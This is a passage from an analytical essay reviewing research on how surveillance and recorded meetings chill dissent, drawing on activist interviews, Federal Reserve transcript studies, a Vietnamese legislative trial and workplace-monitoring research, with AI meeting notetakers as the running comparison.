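For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. All of them had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it, and all were trying to hold their governments to account as opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders or journalists.

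The interviewees overwhelmingly reported censoring themselves. Some had also avoided people they thought the state was watching, and some had been avoided for the same reason. Their groups lost trust as a result, which made it harder to organise. The accounts were very similar despite the political differences between the two countries.

Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, examine the Zimbabwean case in more detail. They describe both digital monitoring and old-fashioned spying, in which people infiltrate private groups on encrypted apps. Encryption cannot protect a conversation from its members, so activists have to worry about each other as well as the technology. Stevens and colleagues also object to treating chilling as a choice between speaking and silence, because most people adapt by changing their words, their audience or their methods.

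In 2026 Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, published a much wider study with Fussey and Murray, *Pushed into the Shadows*. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all targets of digital surveillance. Some had stopped attending certain protests, seeing certain people or using social media. Others carried on but used encrypted channels or made themselves less visible.

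Much of what they gave up was strong language. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* summarises Romero's official report, which was based on the study. Organisations removed critical words from campaign materials, public statements and even reports to their donors, and some relabelled human rights work as neutral "aid". Protesters softened their demonstrations. Daymude and colleagues' model predicts such softening when punishment grows with the severity of the offence.

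The damage to trust went beyond the people under surveillance. In Romero's *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026), colleagues, donors, relatives and even partners kept their distance from them for fear of guilt by association. Romero's *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (2026) describes groups that split up their projects so that trouble with one could not spread to the others, and then struggled to recruit anyone they did not already trust. Some groups deleted websites and archives to protect their staff, and lost the record of their past work.

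These losses matter for deliberation because dissenters often need allies, as in Granovetter's model. Surveillance that makes people afraid to be seen with a known critic silences potential allies as well as the critic. The colleague who agreed aloud with the engineer on Thursday took a similar but much smaller risk, since the transcript links the two of them.

### Who the interviews leave out

The researchers chose interviewees who had been under surveillance or believed they had. This was a sensible way to learn how chilling works, but the interviews cannot show how common it is, because people who lived under the same surveillance and never noticed or cared had no reason to be included. The researchers also could not easily find those who had reacted most strongly. Romero reports that some activists leave human rights work altogether, and they are harder to reach than those still running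 organisations. The interviews may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary citizens and understate it among activists.

The 2026 study averages fewer than two participants per country, so it can show that similar experiences occur in many places, but not whether one country's surveillance does more harm than another's. Fussey and Murray worked on all three projects, so the projects' agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same conclusions.

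Interviews also rely on memory. Activists who know that the state has watched them may reinterpret earlier events and conclude that a friend who drifted away for private reasons was afraid to be seen with them. An interviewer with no earlier record of the friendship cannot check this. In groups that informers did infiltrate, people may also have lost trust because a colleague betrayed them, rather than because of monitoring in general.

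Murray and colleagues reply that interviews reveal things traffic data cannot, and that similar themes in many accounts are stronger evidence than one person's assertion. This is convincing when the question is what kinds of change people experienced, since Wikipedia page views could not show that a group had stopped trusting its newest members. The argument is less convincing about the size of the change, because a hundred people can misremember in the same direction.

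### Why an office notetaker is different

Zimbabwe and Uganda are known for repressing their critics, and Zimbabwe has many documented cases of torture, arbitrary detention and enforced disappearance. When activists there become careful, it is impossible to tell how much of their caution comes from surveillance and how much from the violence that may follow it. An employee who objects to a release may lose a promotion, but an activist recorded by the same transcript technology would have far more to lose.

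Murray and colleagues argue that chilling comes from fear of the consequences wherever it occurs, and that context changes its degree more than its nature, so they do not regard the setting as a limitation. Research in democracies gives them some support. Stevens and colleagues describe a study of more than 70 American activist organisations in which surveillance also damaged trust and led groups to avoid contentious issues. In New York, Muslim students whom the police had monitored avoided political conversations because they feared informers. British activists who discovered undercover officers in their groups came to question every relationship, but most did not give up. The researcher who interviewed them described their work as "derailed" rather than chilled.

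Police still regarded all of these groups as a threat. People in an office usually know when a notetaker is recording them, and they can use the notes. The engineer and the manager also both want the fraud filter to work, whereas an opposition party and a repressive government have opposing goals. A manager who thanks the engineer for a recorded warning gives the team evidence that objecting is safe, which a secret police force has no reason to do.

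Activists have some protections that employees lack. They can use false names, move to encrypted channels or meet people their government has never heard of. An employer knows who attended each meeting and may own every channel the staff use. The threat at work is milder but harder to avoid, so knowing that Zimbabwe is violent or that an office is friendly isn't enough to predict how much people will hold back.

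## Committees whose private meetings became public record

To find out how a record changes a meeting, researchers need to know what people said when they thought no outsider would ever read it. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), has transcripts of about 17 years of such meetings because its staff kept them without telling most of the speakers. The meetings were held by the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. At full strength, the committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time.

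### How members learned about the transcripts

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the transcripts came to light. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings, typed nearly verbatim transcripts to help them write the minutes, and later recorded over the tapes. Members knew they were being taped but believed that no tapes or transcripts were kept. In fact, staff had filed a copy of every transcript.

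In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, pressed it to disclose more. During a conference call on 15 October to prepare for a hearing, most committee members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Alan Greenspan, the chair, opposed publication. He told Congress that members tested half-formed ideas on each other and often changed their minds, and that if they expected publication the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under continued pressure, the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally adopted the same rule for new meetings in February 1995, but members had thought this very likely since the autumn of 1993.

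The opening of the committee's records is an unusually clean natural experiment. The news surprised most members, and the committee did not open the records because of how its discussions were going. The taping did not change, so researchers can separate the effect of expecting future readers from the effect of having a recorder in the room.

### What career-concerns theory predicts

A five-year-old transcript can still affect what politicians, colleagues and future employers think of the person who spoke, even though it is no use to an investor guessing next month's interest rate. In career-concerns theory, people act partly to influence what outsiders conclude about their ability, because a reputation for expertise brings better jobs or is pleasant to have.

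The theory predicts two effects when outsiders can see more. The discipline effect is that observed people tend to prepare better and work harder. The conformity effect is that they tend to stay close to the expected or majority view, since someone unsure of their own ability does not want to be the only one who turns out to be wrong. The same person could show both effects. If the engineer in the Thursday meeting expected readers, they might bring failure rates from past releases and also leave out the remark about making the quarter.

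Newcomers should react more than veterans because outsiders know less about them. In a one-period version of a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, the weight that observers give to new evidence about someone is

p / (k + p)

where k is how much they already know about the person and p is how clear the new evidence is. Suppose k is 4 for a newcomer and 19 for a veteran, and p is 1. The next meeting then accounts for 20% of the newcomer's reputation and 5% of the veteran's. If transcripts double p, the figures become 33% and 10%, so the newcomer's incentive to impress grows much more. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, made a similar point about conformity, remarking that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed opposes the governors more mildly.

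The prediction that people will conform holds only if they are unsure of their own ability. In models where they know their ability, those with poor information may take unusual positions to look clever. The novices in the Zurich laboratory committees, who knew they were novices, similarly refused to give way when observed.

### Finding dissent in the text

Hansen and colleagues studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, about four years on either side of the discovery, and followed only the 19 members serving in autumn 1993. This excluded the academic economists President Clinton appointed from 1994 onwards, who might have made the discussion more technical regardless of the disclosure rule.

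They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, so better preparation should be easiest to see there. Conformity should appear mainly in the policy discussion, where Greenspan proposed a decision and the others responded.

Votes were a poor measure of dissent under Greenspan because nearly all were unanimous or close to it. The economist Ellen Meade had already read the transcripts and recorded 1,205 preferences that members voiced, noting whether each person agreed with Greenspan, wanted a lower interest rate or wanted a higher one. Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, based on which words tended to occur together. They then used the topics that best predicted the dissents in Meade's record to calculate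 how likely each member was to have dissented in each meeting.

This measure can detect shifts too slight for Meade's three categories. However, it infers dissent from the topics members discuss, so a member who raised dissenters' usual worries and then sincerely backed Greenspan could still look like a probable dissenter.

### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues first compared the average member before and after November 1993, allowing for recessions, economic uncertainty and the length of the meeting.

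| Change per member after November 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10%, weak evidence | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10%, not significant | −16% |
| Questions | −3%, not significant | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | not measured | −1%, not significant |

Members had made an average of 6.31 statements each in the policy discussion and now made 0.99 fewer, a drop of 15.7%. They also used more words overall, so the average statement grew from about 49 words to about 75. Members seem to have read out more prepared remarks and argued back and forth less, as Greenspan had feared.

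Predicted dissent, however, hardly changed from its starting level of somewhat below 20%. The margin of error allows for a fall of about three percentage points or a rise of about five. Members were asking far fewer questions, but a researcher who measured only dissent might have concluded that publication had no effect.

Publication may not explain all of these changes. Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, and if they cut short interjections, the number of statements would fall even if nobody spoke differently. An influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor may also have made central bankers everywhere more technical.

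### Newcomers compared with veterans

To deal with these rival explanations, Hansen and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two kinds of people changed instead of how much everyone did:

y = member + meeting + a × experience + b × (after × experience) + error

Here y is any of the measures, experience is the number of years someone has worked in the Fed system, and "after" is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. The member term removes lasting differences between people, and the meeting term removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession or a new editing policy. b is then the change in the gap between newer and more experienced members.

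For numbers mentioned in the economic discussion, b was −0.21. A newcomer therefore added about 4.2 more numbers per meeting (20 × 0.21) than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, roughly half the earlier average of 8.32. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics in this part of the meeting. Both results fit the discipline effect.

Relative to those veterans, newcomers cut their statements by 34% and their questions by 52% in the policy discussion, and their predicted chance of going along with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points. They also kept to fewer topics. These results fit the conformity effect. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990, they found almost no such differences, so the two groups' behavior was probably not already diverging before the discovery.

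The finding on dissent is the least secure. When the researchers replaced their predictions with Meade's record of who had dissented, newcomers still dissented less, but the difference was no longer significant. It also lost significance when they sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40. The findings on statements and questions are more secure because they come from simple counts.

The design also has no comparison group whose meetings stayed private. If publication had silenced newcomers and veterans equally, the meeting term would have absorbed the whole effect and b would be zero. Average dissent did not clearly change, so newcomers may have dissented about as much as before while veterans dissented more.

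### Whether preparation made up for lost candour

Members have more to tell their colleagues when they study harder, but they tell them less when they hide their doubts. To weigh these effects against each other, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by whether others took up their topics, assuming that people do this when a colleague has something useful to say.

Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how closely the mix of policy topics in that member's remarks matched the mix in other members' later remarks, either in the same meeting or at the next one. They then scored members much as Google's PageRank scores web pages, so influencing an influential colleague counted for more. After November 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee rose relative to that of veterans. Their influence on Greenspan's remarks at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%,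 depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Influence on Greenspan matters because the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy he opposed. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

The scores show that newcomers' topics became better predictors of what others would talk about, but they are weaker evidence that anyone learned more from newcomers. If a newcomer who was anxious to fit in guessed that Greenspan would soon focus on productivity and raised it first, the newcomer would look influential while conforming. Greenspan would also appear influenced if he took up a newcomer's topic only to dismiss the argument. A warning that someone kept to themselves would not appear in the scores. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

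### Other studies of the transcripts

Meade and David Stasavage had used the 1993 discovery in a 2008 study. As Hansen and colleagues report, it found that members voiced less dissent from Greenspan once they expected publication. The two teams' findings differ partly because Meade and Stasavage used the hand-coded preferences, while Hansen and colleagues predicted dissent from topics. This makes Meade and Stasavage's finding the more direct evidence about dissent. Its cause is less certain, though, because they compared only average dissent before and after, and changes in the economy could explain some of the fall.

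Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, measured how often members gave reasoned arguments and found that publication had no independent effect. Hansen and colleagues report that Woolley and Gardner also noticed fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript. Members may therefore have kept giving reasons but responded to each other less. Reasoning was more common when members disagreed more often and took part more equally. The chair also strongly influenced it, so a chair who invites objections might offset some of the effect of a record.

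Most disagreement did not show up in the votes. In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2025) examined 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018, in which only 6.93% of votes were against the decision. They trained a language model to compare each member's statements with the chair's and predict how the member voted. Its output is a score from 0 (strong support) to 1 (substantial opposition). Members could disagree in discussion and still vote with the majority. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan, the president of the Boston Fed, argued for a tighter policy because of the risk of inflation, then voted to leave interest rates unchanged.

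This disagreement, which Tsang and Yang call hidden dissent, is missing from the votes but visible in the transcripts. Minehan spoke almost five years after members learned about the transcripts, so some members clearly continued to disagree on the record. Tsang and Yang's scores rose when inflation rose or unemployment fell, which is another reason to be careful with simple comparisons of the years before and after 1993. They did not test whether publication itself changed the scores.

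Employers could put this method to an uncomfortable use. Tsang and Yang needed 3,950 examples, each pairing one member's remarks at one meeting with that member's vote. A company with enough transcripts and a record of who opposed which decisions could train a similar model to rank its staff by how much they disagree with their manager, including those who always accept the decision in the end.

*Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) found that FOMC members learn from one another during meetings and influence each other from one meeting to the next. The emotional tone of members' language also strongly predicted who would dissent, which suggests that a neutral summary could remove an early sign of disagreement.

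### The governors who stopped voting no

Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, cite figures that seem to show a much larger chilling effect. From 1957 to 2013, regional presidents cast 241 dissenting votes and governors cast 208. But presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013, which leaves only four for governors. Subtracting the later years from the totals gives these yearly rates:

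| Dissenting votes per year | 1957–1993 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Regional presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The discovery of the transcripts is a poor explanation for the whole change, although the timing fits. The Fed already published members' votes before 1993, so the new rule mainly exposed what they said. It also applied to Reserve Bank presidents, who continued to dissent.

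Calomiris and Mamaysky suspect that governors settle their differences outside the meeting. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, who joined the board in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits could make a public vote against the chair unnecessary or awkward. Meyer arrived too late to know whether the visits began because of the transcripts. If they did, publishing the transcripts moved some of the disagreement out of the recorded meeting.

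Research on what governors said is mixed. A 2015 study by Cannon, which Calomiris and Mamaysky describe, found that members made fewer but longer comments after 1993, and that governors changed more than presidents. Hansen and colleagues found that the differences between newcomers and veterans were stronger when the analysis left out every governor except the chair. Both findings can be true, because governors as a group may have changed most while experience may have mattered more among presidents.

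Governors have since begun to dissent again. In July 2025 two of them, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, both voted to cut interest rates. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports several later cases. In October 2025 Governor Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut than the committee chose, while the president of the Kansas City Fed wanted none. In April 2026 Miran voted for a cut, and three presidents objected to a hint in the committee's statement that cuts were coming. In October 2026 Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, both voted for a rise. The headline is wrong about 1992, since Governor Edward Gramlich and the president of the Dallas Fed both voted for a cut in September 2002, but such pairings are rare.

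The Fed had been publishing transcripts for decades by then, so publication did not silence governors permanently. Other conditions must matter a great deal. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, and Tsang and Yang's results suggest that members disagree more when inflation rises. The leader may matter too. *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) lists how soon each chair first faced a dissenting vote. Janet Yellen faced one at her first meeting, Jerome Powell faced none until his eleventh, and Kevin Warsh faced three at his second, all under the same transcript policy.

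A committee member who votes against the majority is sometimes siding with someone in power. Miran, who had been an economic adviser to President Trump, disagreed with his colleagues but agreed with the president, who wanted lower interest rates. Cook, whom Trump has tried to fire, voted the opposite way. In an office, someone who objects to a manager's plan on a recorded call may likewise be trying to please the manager's boss.

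### A randomised trial in Vietnam's assembly

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), by Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, tested publicity on legislators by assigning it at random, which nobody had done with the Fed's committee. Vietnam has a single ruling party, but delegates to its National Assembly can question ministers in televised sessions. The researchers had an online newspaper publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, including what they had said in these sessions. Because the sessions were already on television, the profiles mainly made each delegate's record easier to find, much as AI search does with old meetings.

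On average, the profiles did not change how delegates behaved. But in provinces where more people used the internet, delegates with profiles asked fewer questions and were less critical than delegates without them. They were also less likely to be re-elected, so their caution may have been justified.

The average result is the most reliable, because the researchers chose the delegates at random. They could not randomise internet access. Well-connected provinces also differ from others in wealth and many other ways, and one of those differences may have made their delegates react more strongly to the profiles.

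The trial also shows that the effect of publicity depends on who has power over the speaker. A newer Fed member who impressed readers could gain a better job or a stronger reputation. In Vietnam the party largely controls who can stand for the assembly, so a delegate could gain little from impressing voters with a sharp question and could lose their seat by annoying the party. Publicity therefore gave delegates a reason to conform but little reason to prepare better.

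### Publication delays and unrecorded discussion

Central banks have tried to keep the benefits of a record without losing candour, mostly by delaying its publication. Hansen and colleagues, and Tsang and Yang, describe the following arrangements.

| Central bank | What it publishes fairly soon | What it publishes years later |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Minutes, after three weeks | Transcripts of whole meetings, after five years |
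| Bank of England | Minutes | Transcripts of the second day of each meeting, after eight years |
| European Central Bank | Written accounts of the discussion | Full minutes, after 30 years |

A longer delay should weaken both the discipline effect and the conformity effect, because fewer readers will still have power over the speaker. Even a five-year delay did not prevent the changes at the Fed. AI notetakers often produce transcripts without delay, so a manager can read one the same day. This might make employees more cautious than Fed members were, though few employees expect journalists and historians to study their words.

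The Bank of England also separates two kinds of discussion. When Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed the Bank's transparency policy in 2014, members of its interest-rate committee were in the habit of debating freely on the first day and reading out prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day but not the first. Hansen and colleagues think this fits their findings, because members have finished thinking by the second day and have little spontaneous debate left to lose, while knowing that people will read the transcript encourages them to prepare a coherent argument. But outsiders never see the discussion in which someone might have changed their mind, and they cannot check whether the prepared reasons were the ones that mattered.

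Warsh also suggested that inexperience would affect members only in their first six months. Hansen and colleagues tested this by leaving out each member's earliest meetings. Their results weakened somewhat but largely held.

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026, calling for a "good family fight" among its members. He has since reduced what the Fed tells the public soon after its meetings. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the statement after his first meeting had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and gave no hints about future decisions. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅改革落地* that questions at his press conferences now last about 30 minutes instead of 45.

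Warsh is also changing the meetings. In October 2027 the committee will discuss long-term strategy without voting on interest rates or issuing a statement. Warsh has said members need time to reconsider large questions. From 2028 only six of the eight meetings each year will include a vote, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). Current officials mostly seem to support the new schedule, but some former officials worry about combining it with so little explanation. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argues that markets cannot prepare for concerns the Fed never mentions.

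It is too early to say whether these reforms encourage dissent. Three members voted against the decision in July 2026 and two in October, but four did in April, before Warsh took over. The reforms also mainly affect what the public learns within days or weeks, whereas the research on the FOMC concerns transcripts released years later. If the Fed transcribes its strategy meetings like any other, members will explore unfinished ideas on the record. Bank of England policymakers can avoid this because the first day of their meetings is private.

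Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, has called for the Fed to publish its transcripts and staff forecasts sooner so that the public can hold it to account (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). A shorter delay would let outsiders question members still in office about their reasons. Newer members would also speak knowing that these outsiders could still affect their next appointment.

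## Studies of monitoring at work

Outsiders read the Fed's transcripts years later, and few of them had any power over the speakers. Most employees work for someone who can read the record immediately and who decides their pay. Researchers have studied such workplaces since the 1980s, usually under the name electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse employees' work. Much of this research concerns keystrokes, call times and output, and only a few studies examine whether monitored employees object less.

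### Small average effects

Two teams have combined the results of earlier studies. Ravid, White and colleagues covered 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), then 94 samples with 23,461 people in an enlarged version in 2022. In the enlarged version, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but monitored workers were more stressed. Siegel, König and Lazar covered 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (2022) and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance.

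These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff. If the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. The effect on job satisfaction is about the same size.

The correlations also vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If it follows a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies are mostly from call centres, whose call-timing software has little in common with tools that transcribe arguments.

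Neither team measured dissent. The closest outcome is contextual performance, which means helping colleagues and contributing in other ways outside the job description. In the 2020 analysis, its correlation with monitoring was −0.01 across nine samples. But someone who stopped criticising the boss and kept helping colleagues could get the same score, so these results do not show that monitoring has little effect on dissent.

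### What makes monitoring easier to accept

Workers think better of monitoring when their employer is open about it. Ravid and colleagues found that openness correlated with favourable attitudes (0.24) and job satisfaction (0.38). Letting workers influence how and when they are monitored also correlated with favourable attitudes (0.24). More invasive monitoring tracks people in more ways, singles out individuals or gives them less control. It correlated negatively with attitudes (−0.17) and performance (−0.22), although the performance figure comes from only six samples.

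Giving employees a reason for monitoring may improve their performance more than it reduces their stress. When the reason was safety or administration, monitoring had a correlation of 0.20 with performance on main tasks. When employers gave no reason, the correlation was −0.05, too close to zero to mean much. Monitoring was associated with similar increases in stress in both cases. But Siegel and colleagues found no strong evidence that the purpose of monitoring affected satisfaction, stress or performance.

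The 2020 analysis had only two samples on whether openness reduces stress, which was too few to analyse. If an employer explains its AI notetaker carefully, staff may therefore think the arrangement is fair but be just as nervous about what they say.

*Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry* (Öngel, 2026), a survey of 665 unionised Turkish metalworkers in 109 workplaces, complicates the case for openness about how monitoring systems work. It found that 56% of the workers did not know how the systems that assess them reach decisions. Those who were surest that they did know felt the most pressure from monitoring, averaging 3.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.04 among those surest that they did not. Öngel's explanation is that workers in closest contact with the systems both understand them better and have stronger opinions about them. The survey cannot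 show that explaining a system makes it more oppressive, but workers can evidently understand a system well and still feel pressured by it.

### A curtain in a phone factory

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone factory in southern China with about 14,000 staff. Managers could see almost everything, with clear views across the whole floor and hats in different colours for different ranks. Three students worked on the assembly lines without telling their co-workers that they were researchers, and gathered about 800 hours of observations.

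Colleagues soon taught the students to do the same job in two ways, using the official method when a manager, customer or auditor was in sight and a faster one the rest of the time. Lines therefore slowed down when managers watched them. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty.

The workers plainly disagreed with the official methods, but they kept quiet only partly out of fear. They expected trouble if someone caught them, though the students saw nothing harsher than a few warnings. Workers also thought persuading managers would take more effort than it was worth, because managers wanted data that workers did not have. One woman who had risen from the assembly line to a training job said, "we can't make a case for our findings", and a promise not to punish anyone would not have solved that problem.

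Bernstein later returned to run an experiment meant to make the lines more visible. When engineers put up a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that everyone would be much more productive with curtains all the way round, so Bernstein tested that idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, worked behind curtains for five months, and Bernstein compared these four groups with 28 others.

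Output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output elsewhere fell from 219 to 218. Depending on the statistical model, the curtains added 14.5 to 24.9 devices an hour, or about 7% to 12%. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing and so had little reason to try harder for a researcher's benefit. But only two physical lines had curtains, so something else that happened on either of them could account for part of the gain.

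Behind the curtains, workers tried 16 new ideas in the first week. They learned each other's jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. The curtained lines also became the noisiest in the factory because people talked so much. Workers displayed a whiteboard outside the curtain with hourly figures that always met the target, but kept the real figures on computer monitors inside. A team with an AI notetaker could similarly keep serious disagreements out of the transcript by having them elsewhere.

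The workers kept their improvements secret for about a month, until analysts noticed the higher output and people came inside to see what had changed. By then the workers could show results instead of an untested idea. Greenspan had defended private Fed meetings on similar grounds.

The experiment comes close to separating the effect of recording workers from the effect of people watching them. Computers counted every line's output throughout, and managers could see the counts, so the curtain removed only the onlookers. Workers still experimented freely, because the computers recorded their results but not their methods. An AI transcript exposes more, since it preserves the false starts and bad suggestions that come before a decision.

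However, the curtain study cannot show how much a manager's power to punish matters. Some of the onlookers whose view the curtain blocked had no authority over the line and got in the way. Workers gave about equal credit to three benefits: fixing problems as they arose, testing ideas before having to explain them, and being interrupted less. The last has little to do with punishment.

### Monitored workers who break more rules

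Monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant staff, but it may encourage others. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to disregard instructions, take unapproved breaks and work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor staff more closely where people already break rules, so the team also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. When everyone was then given a chance to cheat, that half cheated more.

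Their article does not give the size of the difference. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and behaviour that harms the employer, based on 11 samples. That suggests a small effect, but Siegel's data include earlier work by Thiel's team, so the two results are not independent.

Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. In their experiment, monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. If this also happens in recorded meetings, an engineer might not mention a risk and leave it for whoever reads the transcript to notice. The experiment did not test this, and it studied cheating, which is very different from dissent. An employee who works slowly out of resentment may be protesting, but managers do not find out what the complaint is.

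Participants cheated less when they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the person running the study behaved and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. People under the same surveillance could still behave differently, so the conduct of those in charge must matter as well as the monitoring. But the researchers did not vary whether those in charge could punish anyone, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of that power.

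### Workers with nobody to object to

Employee voice means workers raising problems, objections or ideas with those who can act on them. Research on why employees stay silent usually assumes there is a manager who could listen. In *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) studied food-delivery workers whose apps assign, evaluate and reward their work, usually without any human manager.

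Duggan and colleagues call the result "enforced silence". Older research divides silent employees into those who have given up, those who fear retaliation and those who want to protect the organisation. A courier may fit none of these groups and be willing to complain but have no one to complain to. Customers and restaurants, which also affect couriers' ratings and earnings, sometimes worsened this silence and sometimes relieved it.

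Most offices with an AI notetaker still have a manager to talk to, so this finding does not transfer directly to them. It would become more relevant if managers stopped attending meetings and relied on summaries. An employee could then speak freely to colleagues and still never reach anyone who could change a decision.

*Silenced by design*, by Erbil and Özbilgin, draws on interviews with 41 gig workers in Turkey and describes several kinds of silence occurring at once. The apps gave workers no real way to negotiate or appeal. Workers came to regard the apps' scores as objective, blamed themselves for bad ones, and changed their behaviour to avoid penalties. This resembles Foucault's account of people who learn to supervise themselves. The workers still exchanged information and support in encrypted chat groups.

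Turkey's government also restricts organised labour. Fewer than 14% of workers belong to a union, and the state routinely suspends strikes on national security grounds. Erbil and Özbilgin treat the apps and the state as joint causes of the silence. Their interviews therefore cannot show how much of the silence would remain if the same apps operated in a country where workers could organise freely, or if a human dispatcher replaced the app.

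Among the Turkish metalworkers, who did have a union, 18% said they had no chance to object to or correct an unjust decision by the system. Their union did the research and has long campaigned against intrusive monitoring, so it has an interest in the result, although 18% is not a very alarming figure. The survey also provides little evidence about recorded speech, because only 4% of the workers thought the systems collected sound or video, while 65% thought they measured output and pace.

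Of the 158 workers in Öngel's sample who knew they had a performance score, 64% said it affected their pay, bonus or continued employment at least in part. A third of the whole sample did not know whether they had a score.

### Complaints that managers never hear

Workers who do not complain to their employer may complain elsewhere. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance from 2019 to 2022 and interviewed 10 workers and managers. People sympathised with each other, looked for ways to fool the software, slowed down or quit, but they mostly acted alone.

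The posts are better evidence of what workers do about surveillance than of how common each response is. People with no complaint have little reason to write about monitoring, and 78 of the 200 posts came from two political forums, r/antiwork and r/WorkersStrikeBack. The researchers also left out posts that drew few comments, which probably removed some of the duller experiences.

The study offers only indirect evidence about organising. Sum and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers used surveillance to deter staff from forming unions, but Reddit posts cannot show whether fear stopped workers from starting a campaign. The workers who posted may have relied on individual tactics because surveillance kept them apart. Five of the nine forums were for remote workers, so many may also have had few colleagues to organise with.

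The consequences of complaining where the employer can't hear depend on the job. A courier who vents in an encrypted group gets sympathy and perhaps a useful tip. If the engineer on the fraud filter team does the same, the release goes ahead because the manager who could stop it never hears the objection. A survey that measured only whether colleagues talk to each other about problems would not detect this difference.

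### Being recorded and being punished

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. Representatives can raise objections that individual workers would rather not make themselves, so one might have expected them to keep monitoring out of the workplace.

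Large employers might simply be more likely to have both worker representatives and monitoring. To account for this, the researchers compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which workers gain a right to representation. The two groups should be much alike, except that more of the workplaces above the threshold have representatives. Those workplaces also used monitoring more, which suggests that representation itself increases monitoring.

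Belloc and colleagues argue that staff resent monitoring less when representatives can limit what managers do with the data, so employers have more to gain from it. Another explanation for the finding could also be that managers who face an organised workforce want more evidence to use against it. The study measured whether workplaces adopted monitoring, not what anyone said, so it can't show whether individual workers object more or less.

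Their theoretical model is useful here because it treats being recorded and being punished as separate. In the model, a worker's expected loss from dismissal is

(1 − p) × μ × (w − w₀)

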